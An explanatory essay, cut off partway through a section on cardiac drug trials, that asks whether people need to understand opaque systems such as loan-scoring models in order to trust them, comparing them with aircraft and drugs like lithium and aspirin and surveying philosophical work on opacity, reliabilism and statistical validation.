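# Do we need to understand a system to trust it? Aircraft, drugs and algorithmic decisions compared

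## What it means to understand, test and trust a system

Whether people need to understand a system before they can reasonably trust it is a question in the philosophy of science and technology, and a practical one for regulators deciding whether to approve a drug, an aircraft or a piece of software. It has become more important since banks, courts and hospitals began to use algorithms whose steps nobody can follow. A common argument is that people already accept drugs with unknown mechanisms and aircraft they could not explain, so they should also accept an algorithm that has done well enough in tests, even if nobody understands how it works. The strength of this argument depends partly on what "understand", "test" and "trust" mean in each case.

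A passenger boards an airliner. A patient with bipolar disorder takes lithium, a simple salt that psychiatrists have prescribed for decades to steady mood. An applicant asks a bank for a loan, and the bank refuses her because a statistical model, fitted to the records of earlier borrowers, turned her details into a score below the bank's cut-off. None of the three understands how the system involved works, whether it is the plane's engines and flight computers, the drug or the model. But the passenger and the patient use a system for their own ends, while the applicant is a *decision subject*, a person about whom an algorithm helps to decide. She did not choose the model, and she bears much of the harm if its prediction about her is wrong.

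### Who understands what

*Mechanistic understanding* is knowledge of the parts and processes by which a system produces its results. Particular people have or lack this knowledge, so the complaint that "we" do not understand a system is incomplete unless it is clear whether "we" means the user, the operator, the designer, or everyone.

A passenger on a jet knows almost nothing about how it works. The pilot knows how the aircraft responds to the controls and what to do when an engine fails, but probably not the metallurgy of a turbine blade. Perhaps no single person could explain the whole machine, but for almost any part there is an engineer who can explain it, and passengers can rely on that engineer's knowledge in place of their own.

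A patient on lithium cannot turn to an expert who knows how the drug steadies mood, because no one has established this. Psychiatrists do know the dose, the safe level in the blood and the side effects, and chemists understand the substance itself thoroughly.

The loan model could resemble either case. If it is a short list of points that the bank keeps secret, its designer understands it completely, but the applicant doesn't know how it works. If it is a large neural network, a model with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers that a computer has set from data, the designer knows how the training went and can print out every number. But the designer cannot trace, in steps a person could follow, why this applicant scored 540 and not 600.

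Philosophers call the lack of such knowledge *opacity*. The usual definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature means they could never know them all. Not knowing one relevant element is enough for the weaker kind, so under this definition almost everything is opaque to almost everyone. The distinction between the two kinds is more useful. Lithium is opaque to everyone today, but a laboratory might find its mechanism next year. The computer simulations Humphreys had in mind are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice, even if more people shared the work.

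Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, refine the definition by treating the relevant elements as the steps of a justification. A person can fail to know these steps by having no access to them or by being unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in a finite time. Someone who knows a processor's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints a two-word greeting, so the program is not opaque to that person. Of the two loan models, the secret list of points is opaque because people have no access to it, which the bank could fix by publishing it. Publishing the neural network's numbers would give everyone access but make no one better able to survey what it does. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from any person's limits, so more skill or better practice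 would not remove it.

An *opaque system*, or black box, is then a system whose steps from input to output people cannot follow or check.

### Interpretable models and later explanations

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Suppose a lender awards 30 points for each year in the applicant's present job, subtracts 80 for a missed payment in the past year, and lends at 100 points or more. An applicant with three years in her job and one missed payment gets 90 − 80 = 10 points. She can check the sum and see that the missed payment did not decide the outcome, because without it she would have had 90 points and the lender would still have refused. She can see the whole rule, but it may still be unfair or inaccurate.

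A *post hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterwards by a second method that approximates the model. One common technique makes many slight changes to the applicant's details, records the score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show her income as the main reason for the refusal. That could be useful, but it could also be wrong. If income and postcode are correlated in the data, the formula may attribute to income an effect that postcode had in the model. Some mismatch is hard to avoid, because if the formula agreed with the model for every possible applicant, the bank could use the formula instead. An applicant who receives such an explanation has therefore learned something about the bank's model, but she still needs a reason to believe that the explanation fits her case.

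### Reliance, trust and justified trust

To *rely* on a system is to act in a way that will turn out badly if the system fails. *Trust* is an attitude, a settled expectation that the system will do its job. It makes a person willing to stop checking. A villager who crosses the only bridge over a river relies on it even if he suspects the planks are rotten. A man may completely trust his cousin's method for picking shares, on no evidence, and never put money into it.

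*Justified trust* is reliance on a system by someone who has good enough grounds to expect that it will do what they need. It depends on those grounds, not on the person's feelings or the outcome. A frightened flyer who knows the accident statistics and boards anyway has justified trust, although she would hardly say that she trusts the plane. A patient whom a well-tested drug happens to harm still had good grounds for taking it, and winning a bet does not mean that a gambler had good grounds for placing it.

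Some philosophers keep the word "trust" for relations between people. In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier described Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. In this stricter sense, a passenger trusts the people who build and maintain an aircraft but only relies on the aircraft itself. The distinction matters for von Eschenbach's (2021) argument, in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, that transparency is necessary for trust. The paper also recommends making the whole arrangement of people and technology around an AI system more trustworthy. The claim about transparency is plausible as an account of what people want from those who hold power over them, but it is harder to defend as an account of justified trust, because passengers see almost nothing of how an aircraft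 works. Defending it would require saying that it is enough for somebody else to see how the system works, which leaves open who that must be.

The applicant fits these terms awkwardly because the bank, not the applicant, relies on the model. The bank may have excellent grounds for relying on it, if the model keeps losses on bad loans low across thousands of customers, but the applicant may still have no reason to care about those grounds.

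### Four grounds for accepting a system

One possible ground for trust is knowing how the system works. An engineer who knows the strength of a steel beam and the load on it can predict whether the beam will hold before anyone has stood on it, even for loads that nobody has tried. The prediction can be wrong if the engineer's account leaves something out, such as corrosion or a bad weld.

*Statistical validation* is evidence from counting successes and failures in tests, without reference to how the system works. A large drug trial provides this kind of evidence. The evidence covers the conditions of the test, and showing how far it applies beyond them requires further argument.

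A *service record* is the same count taken from ordinary use. It includes failures caused by weather, wear and misuse that testers didn't anticipate. But it builds up only after people have been exposed to the risk, and a redesign or software update can make part of it irrelevant. It also includes only the failures that someone notices. An airliner crash is always noticed, but a bank that rejects an applicant who would have repaid a loan may never find out.

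The remaining ground for trust is control over how the system is developed. This can mean a disciplined process with written requirements, reviews and records, which is a large part of how aircraft software gets approved. More strictly, it can mean a proof that the system meets its specification in every case. In practice, people combine grounds. Durán and Formanek, for instance, defend reliance on opaque simulations by citing several sources of reliability, a position they call computational reliabilism.

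### A proof that computers checked

A recent case in mathematics suggests that relying on a proof requires less understanding than it may seem to. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking.

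The next day Lean's users certified the result. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and a deliberately varied set of checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spate of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. The response included writing a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

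The proof is correct, but people do not yet understand it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and found no error. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still reduced the theorem to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said, "We don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and learn from. Adopting their usage would change what mathematicians call Alpöge's result without weakening the evidence that the hypothesis is true.

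People still had to understand the statement, but only the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) contains a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would accept no proof of it. Such mismatches occur in practice. Xena reports that around 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and adds that OpenAI never claimed it did.

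This is a serious limit for the loan model. A programmer might prove that the score never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same. But no theorem about the software can establish that an applicant will repay, because that is a claim about the person's future.

### What a clean test record supports

Testers often report that nothing went wrong. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many chances there were for something to go wrong.

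Suppose that each of n trials has the same probability p of failure, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the chance of failure in another. A single trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, and all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

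(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1% (the exact solution is 0.994%). If the true failure rate were 1%, a run of 300 successes would happen about 4.9% of the time. The bound marks the failure rate above which such a run would be surprising. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

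Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Regulatory guidance favours it for assigning a frequency to a side effect that doctors report only once the drug is on sale, but according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the figure can be higher than the real one. With 300 trial patients, the rule would give an upper limit of one in 100 for a side effect that affects one person in 100,000.

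The arithmetic also works only if any failure would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. The trials may not be independent, either. Three hundred landings in calm weather share a condition, so they provide little evidence about the chance of an accident in a storm, and more landings in calm weather would add little.

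Showing this way that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. For one in a billion it takes about three billion, far more than anyone could run on a new airliner before it carries passengers. Small groups within a test also provide too few trials to show that a risk is very low. If 30 of the 300 patients were over 75, the absence of failures bounds the risk for that group alone at about 10%.

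## The argument that proven performance is enough

People usually make the case for trusting a well-tested opaque algorithm in a sentence or two. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are justified in relying on drugs and aircraft.
2. Statistical evidence justifies this reliance, and knowledge of mechanism does not.
3. Developers can give an algorithm statistical evidence of the same kind and strength.
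4. Evidence that is good enough for a population is good enough for using the system on each person in it.

Therefore, the fact that nobody understands a validated algorithm is no reason to refuse it.

The argument that proven performance is enough requires only that people be justified in relying on a drug or aircraft without knowing how it works, even if that knowledge has some value. Lithium seems to be such a case. Aircraft are a harder example, because engineers understand almost every part of an airliner, and a passenger's ignorance doesn't show that the engineers' knowledge is unnecessary.

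The premises concern only whether a system works, so the conclusion follows only if understanding has no purpose beyond establishing that. If a bank owes rejected applicants an explanation, they can object to a model that the bank can't explain, even if the model makes no mistakes.

Popular versions of the argument skip most of these steps. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who points out that medicine already accepts black boxes such as electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression, although "we have no idea how it works". *Why We Shouldn’t Fear AI in Healthcare*, an opinion piece from the venture capital firm a16z, suggests that the workings of AI are easier to capture and explain than those of a human mind. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary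 and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability is neither. One of Shen's examples is that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. But the manufacturer does know, so the example shows only that the user doesn't need to know.

### London's case for medicine

The philosopher Alex John London gave a much more careful version of the argument in 2019, and limited it to medicine. He starts from Aristotle's ideal of expertise, in which the master of a craft can both produce a result and explain why the method works. Structural engineers come close to this ideal because they know the loads and materials well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and can justify each decision to an outsider. Many people expect the same of doctors and of any machine that advises them.

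Aristotle also described *empirics*, people with long experience and no theory, who often get better results than people with theory alone. An empiric who knows that chicken is healthy can recommend it, but a theorist who knows that lean meat is healthy can't recommend a meal without knowing which meats are lean.

London argues that much of medicine is closer to the empiric's knowledge than to the engineer's. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Theories of disease are often wrong or incomplete, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Acting on some plausible theories has done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers expected high doses of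 beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a large trial early because more of those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is this poor, careful tests are better grounds for relying on something than an explanation of how it works. If an opaque system detects more disease than a simple one, choosing the simple one puts patients at risk. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some other benefit makes up for this risk. He adds that a readable model can mislead. A doctor who sees that a model uses a negative cocaine test to predict readmission to hospital may wrongly assume that the result points to a treatable cause.

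London's requirements are strict. Regulators should limit a system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and should discourage other likely uses. Developers should test it on several sets of data that reflect the variety of real hospitals, and look for the circumstances in which it fails. Before doctors use it, a prospective trial, which follows new patients over time, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Audits should follow, and continue as medical practice changes.

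London's claim is much weaker than the slogan that people already trust things they don't understand. A high score on stored records would not meet London's conditions, and meeting them for one task would not justify using the system for another. London also contrasts medicine with engineering, where explanations matter because causal knowledge is fairly complete. The argument depends on this difference, which the slogan ignores by treating drugs and aircraft as two examples of the same thing.

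Some enthusiasts for medical AI compare it with drugs but don't want it to go through the same trials. *A recipe to save lives*, a University of Toronto article about an appeal to physicians by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the physician David Naylor, includes the remark that such systems are "not reasonably subject to the same type of testing", although they need careful validation. That may be a sensible view of diagnostic software, but anyone who holds it can't also say that the software deserves trust because it has passed the tests that drugs pass.

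### Accuracy, benefit and the choice of model

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful objection to banning opaque systems from medicine, but they deny that accuracy should therefore come first. A diagnostic system helps a patient only if a clinician acts on its output, and clinicians may ignore a system they can't follow. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would bring better results. It is most common among experts in the relevant field, after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

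Suppose an opaque system flags 90 of every 100 cancers that doctors would otherwise miss, and doctors follow up 60% of those alerts. They catch 54 cancers. If a simpler system flags only 80 but doctors follow up 75% of its alerts, they catch 60. In such a case the preference for accuracy would be the lethal prejudice, as Hatherley and colleagues put it.

This is a good objection to judging a system by its accuracy on stored cases. It is a weaker objection to London's position, because the trial he asks for would already count the cancers that doctors missed by ignoring an alert. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do before such a trial. London would require those who prefer the less accurate model to show that it has some other benefit. Hatherley and colleagues think it is often uncertain in advance which model will help patients more. They add that designers have reason to respect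 clinicians' preference for interpretable systems, even if it is a prejudice, because a system can't help patients if clinicians don't use it.

The charge of lethal prejudice also assumes that simpler models are less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Hatherley and colleagues describe, argues that this is often untrue, especially for data in columns with a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Loan applications contain this kind of data too. Rudin would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model can match them.

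Psychiatrists can't prescribe a version of lithium with a known mechanism, but a bank can usually choose a loan model that people can understand. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that organisations control how opaque their models are, that opaque models often perform only slightly better, and that opacity can help organisations avoid accountability. So when a bank says it can't explain a refusal, it is reasonable to ask why it chose an opaque model and how much accuracy it gained.

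### Computational reliabilism

London's view of medicine rests on a more general idea about knowledge. Alvin Goldman's theory of *process reliabilism*, which the philosopher proposed in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not have to know why the process works, or even that it is reliable. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. Tomorrow's cup will probably be good if a reliable machine made today's good cup, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

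Durán and Formanek based their computational reliabilism on Goldman's theory, with a reliable simulation as the process. Unlike Goldman, they also require researchers to be able to give reasons for thinking their methods of checking are reliable.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reasons to trust a computer simulation. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and then comparing its results with measurements of the real world. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share. One team, for instance, compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that tracked movement between areas. The other two sources are the history of which techniques have succeeded and failed, and expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider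 weak evidence by itself.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and the handling of errors. The second is scientific practice, which covers whether the developers built accepted concepts and theories into the system. The third is social and consists of debate, replication and criticism by other experts. When an AI system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, critics warned that the drug could leave some patients vulnerable to other viruses. The researchers accepted that limit, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. In Durán's view, this exchange helped make the system's output credible.

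Durán denies that accuracy alone makes an algorithm reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, the accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the network had picked up a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because it had no connection to any psychological, social or legal account of crime.

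A defender of purely statistical evidence could answer that this was a bad test. The labels recorded who had a conviction or was wanted by the police, not who is a criminal by nature, if anyone is. That seems right, but a person has to know something about crime and policing to see it. Durán's example therefore supports a requirement to understand the algorithm's subject matter, but not its internal steps.

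*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) takes a similar position on generative AI, meaning models that produce complex outputs such as images or molecular structures. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, sometimes invents a definite structure for a stretch of protein that has none. But it also gives each part of its output a confidence score, and its developers confirmed on proteins outside the training data that low scores pick out these disordered stretches. Biologists can then discount those parts. Rathkopf concludes that we should assess the whole workflow, including the checks, and that people can build a reliable workflow only where they already know the subject well.

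Alvarado objects that using a model rigorously requires knowing how and why it fails, which nobody can generally trace in neural networks. Rathkopf replies that it is enough to know the conditions in which errors occur. Even this may be hard in lending. Biologists can recognise a disordered protein by independent methods, but a bank has no comparable way to tell, on the day of the application, that a particular score is wrong.

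The philosophers who have done most to defend trust in opaque algorithms do not claim that proven performance is enough to decide what to do. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, a person and a system doing better together than either does alone, as one indicator among several. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify a physician in acting on an output, and that the physician must also consider what would be good for the patient.

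### The generality problem

Every belief comes from many processes at once, so anyone who calls a process reliable must first decide which process they mean. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The belief comes from visual perception, but also from visual perception in favourable conditions, and from visual perception in favourable conditions at that exact place and time. These processes may not be equally reliable.

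The loan model raises the same problem. Suppose it predicts correctly for 92% of all applicants, 75% of the self-employed, and 60% of the self-employed who moved house in the past year. If an applicant in this last group is refused, the decision came from a process that is right 92% of the time and also from one that is right 60% of the time. If the bank keeps narrowing the group until she is the only person in it, the accuracy rate becomes either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the model was right about her.

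Philosophers have looked for a rule that identifies the relevant process. In *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Dutant and Olsson prove that one statistical rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same as truth, as in the group of one. In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons proposes defining a mental process by its complete algorithm and the values of everything that affects how it runs. This is easier for software than for minds, since a bank can write down its model exactly. But the same model with the same settings scored all three groups of applicants, so Lyons's rule seems to leave open which applicants the bank should count.

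Some of Durán's claims partly answer the generality problem, though he does not discuss it by name. In *Beyond Transparency* he says that an algorithm is reliable if it tends to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and he accepts that this range may be local. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment. It had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) also proposes tying reliability to stated conditions. A face recognition system tested on uncovered faces would then no longer count as reliable when people put on surgical masks.

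These replies make claims of reliability less misleading, but somebody still has to choose the appropriate range. London's requirement to name a system's approved uses helps in practice because it stops a developer from choosing the range after seeing the results. But it gives the self-employed applicant no reason why the bank should judge its model by the 92% rather than the 60%.

### How anyone knows that a system is reliable

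A system can be reliable without anyone knowing it. To find out, people use other procedures, which must also be reliable. Durán and Formanek illustrate this with a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which begins by placing people at random. If its random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the simulation's results. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

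Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, point out that transparency leads to its own regress. For example, a program that explains an algorithm also needs checking. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks opening the black box would end all doubt. In practice, people often end the regress by comparing predictions with outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid.

Such comparisons are not always possible, though. One suggestion is that when a doctor and a system disagree, the more reliable one's judgement should prevail. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that people already use these systems in high-stakes decisions where it is unclear which is more reliable.

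Humphreys raised the further difficulty that some errors are too rare to change a success rate but serious enough to destroy confidence. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch. Engineers had reused software that had a clean record on Ariane 4, but on the new rocket the number for horizontal velocity was too large for the space the software allowed for it.

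Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a system repeats a serious mistake under similar conditions, the mistake is systematic, and some reliability indicator must have been inadequate, incorrect or missing. For instance, a program called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug misuser because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name, and nobody had checked whether the program could distinguish them from her own.

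The distinction is of little help with a typical loan model because, as Shen notes, the same program with the same input gives the same output every time, so almost any mistake will recur and count as systematic. The bank can then look for the missing check, which helps later applicants. But under Durán's reply, the bank identifies the check after the harm, and justified trust requires good grounds beforehand.

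### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020, Hinton made the case for relying on performance on Twitter, using the example of a cancer patient who must choose between an opaque AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" he asked. Among 1,000 patients, the AI surgeon would cure 100 more, and it is hard to want a ban that would lead to so many more deaths. That reaction depends on the details of the example.

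Hinton stipulates the cure rates, but a real patient would need evidence for them. Suppose the AI surgeon has operated on only ten people and cured nine. A surgeon whose true cure rate was 80% would do at least that well about 38% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the AI is better. If the AI had cured 900 out of 1,000, the evidence would be strong, because a surgeon with an 80% cure rate would almost never do that well. The patient should be much more confident in the second case, although the AI is equally opaque in both.

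The AI researcher Kate Crawford responded by asking about the 10% whom the AI surgeon fails to cure. Suppose a fifth of patients belong to a group that was rare in the training data, and the AI cures 60% of them and 97.5% of everyone else. Its overall cure rate is still 90%, since 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 97.5 = 90. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, patients in the smaller group should choose the human.

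*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* develops Crawford's point by asking whether the two surgeons fail with the same patients. If the AI fails only in the most severe tenth of cases and the human in the most severe fifth, no patient does worse with the AI. But if the AI fails with unusual tumours and the human with small ones, a patient with a large, unusual tumour should choose the human. If the two kinds of failure are independent, both surgeons would fail in only 2% of cases (10% × 20%), and a hospital that always knew which one to use could cure 98%. The human figure is also an average over many surgical teams, some of which may cure more than 90% of their patients.

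People can also be uneasy when the cure rates are equal. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) reports a variation by Vicki Boykis, who works with data, in which a patient chooses between two opaque AI surgeons with the same 80% cure rate. One runs on out-of-date software and the other on spreadsheet formulas. The joke works because a cure rate describes past operations, and people also want to know that someone competent built the system and will maintain it.

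Hinton's patient has only two options. If she could also choose an interpretable AI surgeon with the same 90% cure rate, she would have little reason to prefer the opaque one. She also makes the choice herself, and the surgeon's goal is the same as hers. By contrast, if the bank's model predicts repayment better than its staff do, the bank gains, but the loan applicant may be someone the staff would have judged correctly and the model gets wrong. Shen treats this as a separate and harder problem, in which a person has to trust both a tool and an organisation whose interests may conflict with hers. By Shen's own standard, the applicant has too little evidence to trust the model, because she can't run it at will.

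Hinton's example shows that an AI's opacity is a poor reason to reject it and accept twice the risk of failure, if the patient knows the cure rates for people like her, can choose freely and has no better option. The more of these conditions a real case lacks, the less the example supports relying on an opaque system.

### Whether human experts are any less opaque

A human surgeon is also a black box in some ways. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued in 2019 that critics of algorithms may be applying a double standard. As *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises their argument, people demand from machines a high level of explanation that human decision-makers sometimes fail to reach. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer may sincerely say he refused an applicant because of her short work history when he was reacting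 to her accent. Hinton makes the related point that people can recognise a written number without being able to explain how.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects algorithms merely because nobody can follow their steps, but it is less effective against a more modest demand. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that people ask for some degree of justification, not for full transparency, and that a person who asks "why?" about such a decision wants reasons as well as causes. A loan applicant, for example, can ask the loan officer whether he counted her year of parental leave as unemployment. If he did, she can show him her contract, and he can change his mind. His explanation is useful even if he misunderstands his own psychology, because she can dispute the reason he gave and his manager can hold him to it with the next applicant.

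Questioning a loan officer is a limited safeguard, because a confident officer may give a respectable reason for a prejudiced decision and convince everyone, including himself. An algorithm is easier to test, because the bank can change one detail of an application and see whether the result changes, whereas an officer would remember the first application when judging the second. Treating people and machines alike could also mean demanding more from people, as courts do when they require judges to publish their reasons.

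A language model can now produce a fluent answer about almost any decision, so the ability to answer questions is also not enough to set people apart from machines. The applicant needs to be able to change the result by objecting, and she needs someone to be responsible for that result. A bank could provide both by letting an employee overturn the model's refusals, but the employee would have to learn enough about each refusal to tell whether it was a mistake.

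## What drug trials establish without a known mechanism

Drugs give the best support for the premise that statistical evidence can justify relying on a system without knowledge of its mechanism. A trial can show that a drug works when nobody knows how, and trials have refuted theories that most specialists believed. But researchers also use knowledge of mechanisms to decide which drugs to test and at what dose, and doctors use it to decide who else can safely take a drug that has passed.

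### Why random assignment needs no theory

If doctors give a new heart drug to whichever patients they choose, and those patients live longer than the rest, the drug may have helped, or the doctors may have picked fitter patients. Researchers can compare patients of the same age and blood pressure, but they can only adjust for differences they have thought of and measured.

A *randomised controlled trial* assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison and compares the outcomes. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, fitter patients are as likely to end up in one group as in the other. The same is true of every other trait the patients had before the toss, including traits nobody has thought of.

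The groups can still differ by luck, but statisticians can calculate how likely a given result would be if luck were the only cause. Suppose four of eight patients are randomly chosen to get the drug, and those four recover while the other four don't. If the drug does nothing, the same four would have recovered anyway, and the draw happened to pick exactly them. There are 70 ways to choose four patients from eight, so the probability of this is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. Either something fairly unlikely happened or the drug made a difference, and the calculation doesn't require knowing how the drug works.

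The argument works only if the two groups have the same experience after the draw, apart from the drug. Patients who know they have the real drug may feel better for that reason alone. Trials therefore often use a placebo, an inactive copy of the drug, and keep patients and doctors from knowing who has which. Researchers also have to count patients in their original group even if they stop treatment, because the drug may have made them ill enough to stop.

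Even a perfect trial supports only the conclusion that the drug changed the *endpoint*, the outcome the trial measures, on average among the people who took part. Some patients may have responded differently from the average, and the endpoint may not be what patients care about most.

### What US law has required since 1962

In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. They did not have to show that it worked until 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved thalidomide, because its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data, but the scandal helped to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. These require "substantial evidence" that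 a drug is effective, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

FDA usually required at least two trials to show that a drug works. A 1997 law lets it accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, and in early 2026 the agency's leaders said they would make this the usual practice. Trials don't have to assign patients to treatment at random. In special circumstances, FDA's regulations also allow companies to compare treated patients with records of earlier untreated patients.

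The law does not require anyone to know how a drug works. A company that wants to start human trials has to describe the drug's mechanism in animals, but only if it knows the mechanism. If the mechanism in people is still unknown when the FDA approves the drug, the company must state this on the label.

### Aspirin and lithium

In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported that powdered willow bark had relieved about fifty people with fevers. He had tried it partly because willows grow in damp places, where fevers were common, and he accepted an old idea that remedies grow near the causes of disease. That idea was wrong, but willow bark contains a compound chemically related to aspirin.

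The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but how it worked was unknown until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Randomised trials were not established in medicine for about the first fifty of those 72 years, so people relied on aspirin's service record rather than on statistical validation. In the 1980s researchers linked aspirin in children with flu or chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the brain and liver. Doctors had been giving aspirin to feverish children for decades without recognising this serious risk.

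Trials have validated lithium as a treatment for mania. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxic substance in the body caused mania. While testing this idea, he injected some guinea pigs with lithium salts, and they became calm, possibly because the lithium was poisoning them. He then gave lithium to ten patients with mania and in 1949 reported striking improvements. His first patient later died of lithium poisoning.

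In 1970 the Danish psychiatrists Poul Christian Baastrup and Mogens Schou, with colleagues, published a trial of 84 patients already taking lithium, who were randomly assigned to continue it or switch to a placebo. Within five months, 21 of the 39 patients on placebo had relapsed, and none of the 45 on lithium had. Biochemists have since found several enzymes that lithium inhibits, but nobody has established which of them, if any, explains its effect on mood.

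Psychiatrists do understand how the body gets rid of lithium. The kidneys handle it much as they handle sodium, so a patient who becomes dehydrated, cuts down on salt, or takes ibuprofen or certain blood pressure tablets may retain lithium. The toxic level is not far above the effective one. Lithium's safe use depends on this knowledge, so it is a poor example of a drug that people use without understanding it.

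### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s many American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors who had frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs reliably reduced those beats, so it seemed to follow that the drugs would prevent deaths. This theory was so widely accepted that some cardiologists thought it unethical to give such patients a placebo.

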